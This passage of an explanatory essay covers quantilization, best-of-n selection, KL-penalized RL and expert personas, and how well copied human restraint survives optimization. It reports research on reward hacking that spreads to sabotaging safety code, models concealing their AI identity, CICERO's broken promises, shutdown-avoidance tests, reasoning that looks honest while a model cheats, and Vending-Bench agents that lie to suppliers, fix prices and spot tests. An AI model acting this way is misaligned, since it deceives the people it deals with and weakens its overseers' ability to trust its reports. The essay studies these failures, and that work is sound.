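2. Rank them by expected score, such as the savings on price.
3. Keep the best fraction q of the total weight, and choose at random from what remains, in proportion to the human weights.

When q = 1, the quantilizer is an ordinary imitator. As q approaches zero, its choice approaches the highest-scoring action that any human might take.

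*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states that quantilization is attractive because it makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the human demonstrators. Expected harm is the sum of each action's harm multiplied by its probability, so it can't rise by more than a factor of 1/q either. This holds even for kinds of harm the designers never thought of.

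With q = 0.1, the purchasing agent keeps the highest-scoring 10% of the actions human buyers would take. Out of every 1,000 human actions, 20 are bluffs. If all 20 are among the 100 highest-scoring actions, the agent bluffs 20% of the time, which is the maximum for this q. The table shows how the maximum changes with q, both for bluffing and for a disaster that a human buyer would cause once in a million decisions.

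| Fraction kept (q) | Highest possible rate of bluffing | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

A smaller q gives better prices but a weaker guarantee. At q = 0.02, every remaining action could be a bluff, so the guarantee no longer limits dishonesty, although it still limits the chance of disaster. If the firm wants an action that only one human in a million would think of, the limit on disasters disappears too.

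MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Taylor's result as showing that no other strategy does better while keeping costs this low. It also answers a common objection to AI systems that settle for "good enough", that such a system might achieve its modest target by building another AI that maximizes. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if people would rarely do it, because it weights actions by how likely people are to take them.

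The summary also lists weaknesses. The guarantee is only as good as the human weights, and it weakens when the quantilizer makes a series of decisions. If the quantilizer picks each email separately from the best tenth, it can make a particular pair of emails up to 100 times as likely as a human buyer would, and a particular sequence of six up to a million times as likely. The guarantee therefore might not prevent a fraud that takes six ordinary-looking emails. The firm could rank whole negotiations instead of single emails, but then it would have to predict how each negotiation would turn out.

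Carey tested the idea in three simple simulations with a flawed score, using quantilizers that imitated only the highest-scoring human attempts. In one simulation, a pinball player could pile up points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. RL agents trained on the flawed score exploited it in all three simulations, and the quantilizers did better than these agents on the designers' real aim. Imitating only the top 1% of attempts worked substantially better than plain imitation in a hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only one where the mathematical guarantee applied.

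In best-of-n, a simpler relative of the quantilizer, a model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. This makes any given answer at most n times as likely as it would be if the model answered only once. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to an auction whose winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item. The top-scoring answer is usually good when n is small, but as n grows it is increasingly one that the scoring program overrates, so real quality can rise at first and then fall.

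Adding a safety filter may not fix this. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyze systems that discard the answers a filter rejects and return the highest-scoring one left. If unsafe answers that pass the filter make up a share ε of all answers, and outscore every safe one, the chance of returning an unsafe answer is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

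A filter that caught nine in ten of the purchasing agent's bluffs would still leave bluffs in 0.2% of drafts. If those bluffs always promised the best price, the agent would send one about 2% of the time when choosing from 10 drafts, which is as often as the human buyers bluff, and about 86% of the time when choosing from 1,000. Wachi and colleagues prove that a selection rule that stays close to the model's ordinary output limits this increase for any number of drafts, but the rule can't remove the bluffs the filter missed.

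### Telling a model that it is an expert

Most people who use a language model have no ranked logs or scoring program, so they tell it that it is an expert and hope for better work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives an early example. They asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to continue a document titled "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend). The model wrote that there was no single solution. When they added the name of ARC, a safety research group, to the title, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution, though this stronger claim doesn't show greater knowledge.

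More recent tests suggest that an expert label mostly changes the style of a model's answers. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tried 12 personas on six models. On a broad multiple-choice exam, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended tasks that another model graded out of ten, expert personas scored higher at extracting information (+0.65) and lower at coding (−0.65). Hu and colleagues suggest that the persona shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

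Some personas do increase restraint. On a test that uses tricks to get around safety training, telling a model to be a safety monitor raised its refusals of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%. But in models that had learned to reason by copying another AI, DeepSeek-R1, refusals stayed at 0% whatever the persona. Hu and colleagues think this copying had erased the models' earlier safety training, leaving no safety behavior for a persona to bring out.

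Professional personas can make models less likely to disclose that they are AI. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open models questions such as how they had acquired their knowledge. The models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers under neutral instructions, but in only 36.2% when the instructions gave them a human profession. The rate was 60.1% for a financial advisor and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience. Some models given the neurosurgeon persona described their years in medical school.

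The models were partly following their instructions, which gave them that biography. In a separate experiment with the neurosurgeon, adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised disclosure only from 22.7% to 26.2%, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. An honest surgeon who is asked about her training will mention medical school, but an imitator that copies her answer word for word gives a false answer. Copying what honest people say therefore doesn't ensure honesty when the facts about the speaker are different.

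Neither study tested whether a model given the persona of a star performer breaks more rules to win, which would be the closest test of the purchasing example. Both used post-trained models, so their results mix the effects of conditioning with those of following instructions. A cleaner test would train a base model on ranked logs and compare how often it bluffs at each rank.

### When the likeliest author is an AI

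Conditioning an imitator on expertise relies on the expert being human, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that this assumption fails when the requested work is good enough. An exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by a person in 1990 and by a machine in 2022. The mathematical results of 2026 have begun a similar shift for proofs of famous conjectures. A predictor asked for work beyond human ability may therefore predict what an AI would write, and that AI might not share people's restraint.

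Their main worry is about asking a predictor for something like a complete solution to the alignment problem within a year. Suppose the predictor assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people managing this, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hostile superintelligence already existing in secret and publishing a convincing fake. Given an apparent solution, the fake is ten times as likely as the real thing, so the predictor will probably write the fake. If the request is instead for a modest advance that people have a 10% chance of making, a human author is 100 times as likely as the hostile AI.

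A predictor's best guess at what a manipulative AI would write could mislead the researchers who read it, even if the predictor itself is neither superintelligent nor hostile.

Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep the predicted author human, and find problems with each. Researchers could ask for what people would write if a disaster had destroyed the factories that make computer chips. This makes new AIs less likely, but it can't rule out one that already exists. Researchers could also split the work into small requests, each likely enough to have a human author. But they couldn't feed the answers into further requests, because a large body of research appearing overnight would again suggest an AI author. Removing all AI-written text from the training data might train the predictor to predict only human authors, but it could still predict text that an AI got people to write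 on its behalf.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* offers little direct evidence. A version of GPT-3.5 ended an article on the future of AI with "This article was written by an AI writer." But some post-training may have trained that model to describe itself as an AI, and the article's subject made an AI author more plausible. The paper's argument is stronger than this example, because predicting text well requires accounting for who could have produced it.

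Today's assistants are openly AIs, so for them the danger lies in how the training text portrays AIs. Developers can improve that portrayal by adding documents about well-behaved AIs. Hubinger and colleagues had similarly suggested giving predictors a description of a world where developers build AIs by safer methods. They doubted this would be enough, because someone would first have to know which methods were safe.

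Their last suggestion is to ask for less, treating conditioning as safe only for work that people could plausibly do. If a firm asks for the best price an honest buyer has ever negotiated, the agent still has honest buyers to imitate. If the firm asks for half that price, the most likely explanations for such a deal include fraud, extraordinary luck and an AI with unknown scruples, and the agent may copy any of them. But asking for less gives up most of what a developer might want from a very capable model, which is one reason developers also train on reward.

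## What reinforcement learning does to copied restraint

A firm that wants better prices than its human buyers got can use reinforcement learning (RL) to train its agent directly on price. Without a constraint, RL would push the agent toward whatever scores highest, including lies. The usual constraint is a KL penalty, which lowers the agent's reward for moving away from the imitator it started as. How much of the buyers' restraint survives depends on the size of that penalty and on how accurately the imitator had learned the restraint.

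### The price of a lie

Suppose the imitator takes an action with probability p, and the firm's scoring program gives that action a reward. Training with a KL penalty looks for the probabilities that maximize

expected reward − β × KL(agent ‖ imitator).

The KL term is the average, over the actions the trained agent takes, of log(agent's probability ÷ imitator's probability). With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The designers choose β, and a larger β keeps the agent closer to the imitator. The best solution is

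agent's probability = p × exp(reward/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nothing can beat this solution, because the quantity to maximize equals β log Z minus β times the agent's KL divergence from it. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the agent matches the formula.

The imitator misleads suppliers 2% of the time when a bluff would help. Suppose misleading them earns one more unit of reward than bargaining honestly. The table shows how often the trained agent misleads them at different settings.

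| β | Misleads suppliers | KL cost per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2% | 0 nats |
| 1 | 5% | 0.02 nats |
| 0.5 | 13% | 0.14 nats |
| 0.25 | 53% | 1.4 nats |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 3.9 nats |

At β = 0.25, raising the rate of dishonesty from 2% to 53% adds about 0.51 to the reward and about 0.35 to the penalty, for a net gain of about 0.16. Reinforcement learning can therefore easily override a model's restraint even when its logs show honesty in 98 cases out of 100.

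The size of the reward matters as much as β. A bluff worth four units of reward at β = 1 has the same effect as a bluff worth one unit at β = 0.25. The penalty therefore works like the designer's 50-point deduction for lying, and a large enough reward outweighs it. Only an action with a probability of exactly zero is ruled out whatever the reward, as it would be under a side constraint, and language models normally give every token at least a tiny probability.

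RL also weakens restraint more than other copied habits. The formula leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally rewarded actions unchanged, so the buyers' politeness and turns of phrase can survive training on price. But restraint means passing up a gain, and when the score includes that gain, training favors taking it.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak et al., 2022) treats the imitator as a starting belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. This makes penalized RL similar to asking the imitator for a top buyer's email. The paper also shows that maximizing reward without the penalty makes a language model collapse onto a narrow set of outputs, so developers have a reason to use the penalty that is unrelated to ethics.

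### Why the anchor can slip

The table assumes that the imitator learned the buyers' true rate of bluffing. But suppose no buyer would ever forge an invoice, and the imitator, trained on a finite set of logs, gives forgery a probability of 1 in 10,000. This mistake adds just 0.0001 to its cloning loss. A penalty measured against the real buyers would be infinite for any forgery, but measured against the imitator it is only 9.2 nats for an agent that always forges, which a large enough reward will outweigh.

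In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and Hutter, with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, prove that this gap can be disastrous in new situations. Their imitator is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computer program as a possible model of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any model of the human buyers. Another program behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as the first order above $1 billion, and from then on does whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward.
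2. The second program is only slightly longer. It has to describe the event, the reward and a search for good plans, and each extra bit halves its starting weight.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives some probability to ruthless reward-seeking. The RL agent can switch to it by paying a one-time KL cost, in bits, no greater than the length of the extra instructions.

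If the instructions took 300 bits, the switch would add at most 208 nats. Over a million tokens of the agent's output, that averages about 0.0002 nats per token, which would be very easy to miss.

More data hardly helps. As the data grows, it comes to include the simplest events that were unprecedented before, so the agent has to wait for a slightly more complicated one. But the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, since new road conditions keep turning up however many miles they record.

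No real network considers every program, and the proof assumes an agent clever enough to find the ruthless plan. Cohen and his coauthors therefore tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly released base model. An RL agent built on Mixtral played a teacher, and an unmodified Mixtral played the student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent earned more reward for higher scores. Each agent had a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, instead of a fixed penalty.

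The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the program scored an empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5 out of 1. Agents with 20 nats used much of their budget early on to establish the silence, and continuing it then used almost none. They also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agents' 88.7% of the time, and better than the 10-nat agents' 84.7% of the time.

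A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator would do once in about 22,000 conversations. According to the paper, probably fewer than one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. The agent had apparently amplified the imitator's overestimate of how often teachers do this. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget didn't weaken the effect, and silence became more frequent among the 20-nat agents. Penalties that look small per token can therefore permit a complete change of behavior.

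The experiment supports the claim that simple, unhuman behavior is easy to reach. It doesn't test whether behavior that earns nearly the maximum reward is usually simple, which the theory also depends on. The behavior it produced, a teacher sulking, is far less serious than a catastrophe. The final comparison also included only six agents, after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little.

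The proposed repair is to measure the penalty against the imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model stays on that imitator's list of models, any agent within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the real demonstrator. But staying close to people may limit how far the agent can surpass them.

One commenter on a forum summary of the work by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues wasn't convinced that imitation is more limited than learning from reward. The commenter argued that if a situation is familiar enough to extrapolate what people would reward, it is probably familiar enough to extrapolate what they would normally do. Another replied that reward generalizes farther, because people can recognize a chess win or a cure for malaria even if it took steps they would never have thought of.

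Both are partly right. People can judge many results they couldn't have produced, which is why developers use RL. They can easily recognize a cure for malaria, for example, but a cure that someone obtained by secretly experimenting on patients may look exactly the same. The reward can miss the misconduct in cases where the imitator is also unsure how a person would behave, and an optimizer will tend to find those cases.

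### CICERO and the limits of a human anchor

Meta's CICERO, presented in *Science* in 2022, is an AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Its designers trained it on records of about 40,000 human games. It chose moves by combining a model of human play with a search for good outcomes, weighting likely human moves by the exponential of their expected value, much as in the formula above. Agents that learn only by playing against themselves can settle on conventions that human players don't share, so CICERO stayed close to human play partly in order to cooperate with people.

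CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Meta's researchers tried to make CICERO's messages honest by basing them on the moves it planned, and described it as largely honest and helpful to the people it spoke to. *AI deception* (Park et al., 2024) disputes this. In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea. It then promised England support there and told Germany that England had been fooled. In another game, it attacked an ally and explained that it had expected the ally to attack first.

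A message that matched CICERO's plan when it was sent could still become a broken promise, because CICERO recalculated its moves each turn. Its planner also didn't account for how a betrayal would affect later relationships. This could explain the attack on the ally, but the deal with Germany looks planned. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), by Wongkamjan and colleagues, reports that in about two dozen games CICERO consistently outplayed people but had trouble with deception and persuasion, so its success came mostly from strategy.

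Diplomacy players expect to lie and be lied to, so keeping CICERO close to human play would not have made it honest. Its honesty had to come from the separate rule about messages, which covered what CICERO said at the time but not whether it later kept its word. A purchasing agent trained to stay close to human buyers is more likely to be honest, because most buyers don't lie, but the penalty for departing from their behavior protects only the habits those buyers had.

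### Does RL add anything new?

The formula multiplies existing probabilities. If real RL works this way, it mostly brings out behavior the model learned through imitation, and even a badly trained agent will behave in ways that some person in the data might have. If RL can create new abilities, it might also create ways of pursuing goals that no person has ever used.

Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, counted how many problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. RL-trained models beat their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models caught up and often went ahead when each had hundreds. RL had made the models much more reliable at producing solutions they could already find, and apparently made some rarer solutions harder to reach.

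A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. RL may raise its success rate on the first attempt to 30% without teaching it a new method. Misconduct can become more frequent in the same way. If a base model would commit some fraud once in 100 attempts, training that only elicits existing behavior can still produce an agent that commits it a third of the time.

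Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether later training can teach a model something new. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, which suggests that later training adds little. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models appeared to acquire the skill from scratch. However, solving chess puzzles is a narrow skill, so this result provides little evidence about goals.

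Nobody can settle the question from the mathematical results of October and November 2026 without access to the base models behind them. The answer may matter less for restraint than it seems, because human writing already contains examples of fraud, blackmail and coups that training can bring out.

### Tests of instrumental goals

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) tests whether RL makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, as a means to completing their task. The test has 76 written scenarios, and a second model judges the answers. Models trained directly with RL showed this kind of reasoning roughly twice as often as models tuned on human preferences. But the two groups also differed in size, data and developer, so RL may not explain the gap.

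*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) instead followed a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, giving the same 76 scenarios to 16 copies saved at successive stages of its training. The RL rewarded answers that a program could check, for instance in mathematics and coding.

| Training stage | Share of answers showing instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25% |
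| Preference tuning | 38% |
| RL, step 200 | 46% |
| RL, step 800 | 22% |
| Finished model | 12% |

Comparing the model only before and after RL would have missed the rise in the middle. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% after supervised fine-tuning to 22% at the end of RL. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that acquiring resources or resisting shutdown does little to help a model produce a correct proof or a working program, so RL on such tasks may narrow its behavior toward solving them.

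This is evidence against the idea that any RL steadily builds up a desire for power. The decline could mean that the model stopped reasoning about shutdown, or only that it stopped writing such reasoning down. The numbers are also rough, because one answer changes the rate by 1.3 percentage points, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the finished model.

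Written scenarios can also lead a model to play the sinister AI the story seems to call for. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead gave ten models ordinary, low-stakes computer tasks and checked what they did to the files and settings. Across 1,680 attempts, models rarely broke instructions to gain an instrumental advantage, though most did so at least once. Two Gemini models accounted for 66% of the cases, and three tasks for 85%. If RL itself were responsible, the cases would probably be more evenly spread, so the details of each developer's training probably matter a good deal.

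Instructions can matter more than any of this. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) added a short text encouraging or discouraging instrumental behavior to each prompt. Switching between the two texts changed the rate of this behavior by 79 percentage points in the instruction-trained version of the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but by only 35 points in the base version. With the discouraging text, the instruction-trained version showed the behavior 2.8% of the time.

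Prompts had less effect on the base model, whether they encouraged this behavior or discouraged it. Post-training seems to have made restraint depend more on what the prompt asks for, which fits the finding that chat models obeyed instructions to cheat far more often than people did.

### When cheating in training spreads

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A model trained on programming tasks, for example, can make the tests report success without solving the problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) studied what else a model learns when training rewards such cheating.

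Researchers at Anthropic gave a pre-trained model information about several cheats, in documents or in its prompt, then trained it with RL on real programming tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to getting programs to pass. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training in conversations made it behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved in many tasks where it acted as an agent.

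When researchers told the model to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand their tasks, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehavior fell by 75% to 90%. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play and one who learns to bully by being praised for real bullying. Permission changes what the behavior implies about the character, as it did when users requested insecure code for teaching.

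If that is right, RL makes the rewarded action common and also changes which of the copied characters the model plays. The penalty formula doesn't capture the change in character because it treats each action separately, whereas a network uses the same weights to cheat on a test and to decide whether to lie to a supervisor.

In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute, using openly available models and training tools (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). They easily got models to cheat. In one version, the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat at most settings.

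Misbehavior elsewhere was much less consistent. One small OLMo model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts at one test but gave misaligned answers only 2.5% to 5.5% of the time in the other three. A comparison copy of that model, trained the same way but with the cheats disabled, had also drifted somewhat toward misbehavior. In one setting, the largest model misbehaved less after RL than before. Permission to cheat didn't clearly reduce misbehavior, and the models with the highest rates on two tests had been trained with some form of reframed instruction.

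Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Their models were smaller, and with only three cheats to learn, a model could memorize them without developing a general tendency to cheat. The models may also have had a weaker self-concept, so cheating was less likely to make them represent themselves as bad. Reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct, but nobody has yet fully identified the conditions under which it does.

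In a few of the replication's runs, models with a stronger KL penalty learned to cheat about as often as models with a weaker one, but their written reasoning was more likely to describe an honest attempt at the problem. One plausible reason is that the penalty covers every token. A cheat takes only a few tokens, while changing the pages of reasoning before it would incur a much larger penalty, so the reasoning still reads like a conscientious programmer's. When a reader deleted all the reasoning of one published model, the model still cheated in all 20 attempts.

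The models with a penalty misbehaved less on the other tests than those without one, so the penalty may also have done some good. But a model that stays close to the imitator can still appear to have human diligence after it has stopped being diligent.

### A business with one goal

The current test closest to the purchasing agent is *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. It gives a model $500 and a simulated vending-machine business. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices for a year, and its score is its final bank balance. Its instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximize that balance. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

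Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026, averaging $8,017.59 against $5,478.16 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. Opus 4.6 told a customer it had paid a refund when it hadn't, and deceived suppliers about its purchase history. Futurism reports that it formed a cartel to fix prices in the competitive version. Andon Labs, quoted in an Inc. newsletter, said it also took advantage of a competitor's desperate situation.

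Marks and colleagues use this case to ask where such planning comes from. The persona explanation is that the model draws on the many ruthless traders in its training text, and an order to do whatever it takes makes one of them the most likely character for it to play. The RL explanation is that training on scored tasks has taught the model to pursue the score it is given and treat everything else as an obstacle. Researchers could test between these explanations by having the base model and copies saved during RL run the same business, with and without the phrase "whatever it takes" in their instructions.

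Later models give some indirect evidence. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview behaved much like Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.8's only misconduct was price fixing, which it did less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* then reported a return to worse behavior. In the company's other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. It planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, and it lied to a supplier that another distributor was "quoting lower". Of the 1,000 hypothetical buyers, 20 used the same bluff.

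All these models presumably learned from much the same human writing, and they received similar instructions. The variation between versions therefore probably comes from post-training, though there were few runs of each. This suggests that a model's conduct in business isn't fixed by what it learned from human writing. The persona explanation could still hold, since post-training may select among copied characters.

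Misconduct and profit don't consistently rise together either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182 while inventing supplier bids, breaking agreements with rivals and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three newer models colluded, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and earned less than Opus 5, while GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and earned $14,428.

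A person playing a business game might also bluff and fix prices, knowing that no one gets hurt, so some of this behavior may be good imitation of people playing games. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled details from the paper about it. The model suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were traps, placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. Suspecting a test doesn't always improve a model's behavior, since the model may also treat its victims as fictional and behave worse.

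Evidence from outside simulations is more limited. In an alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that biased reasoning has decreased across successive production models, and offers some evidence that updated RL and alignment training environments are the reason. If so, RL can strengthen or weaken restraint, depending on what it rewards. But the company couldn't identify a single root cause, and its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the problem, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by attacking something it doesn't have permission to attack.
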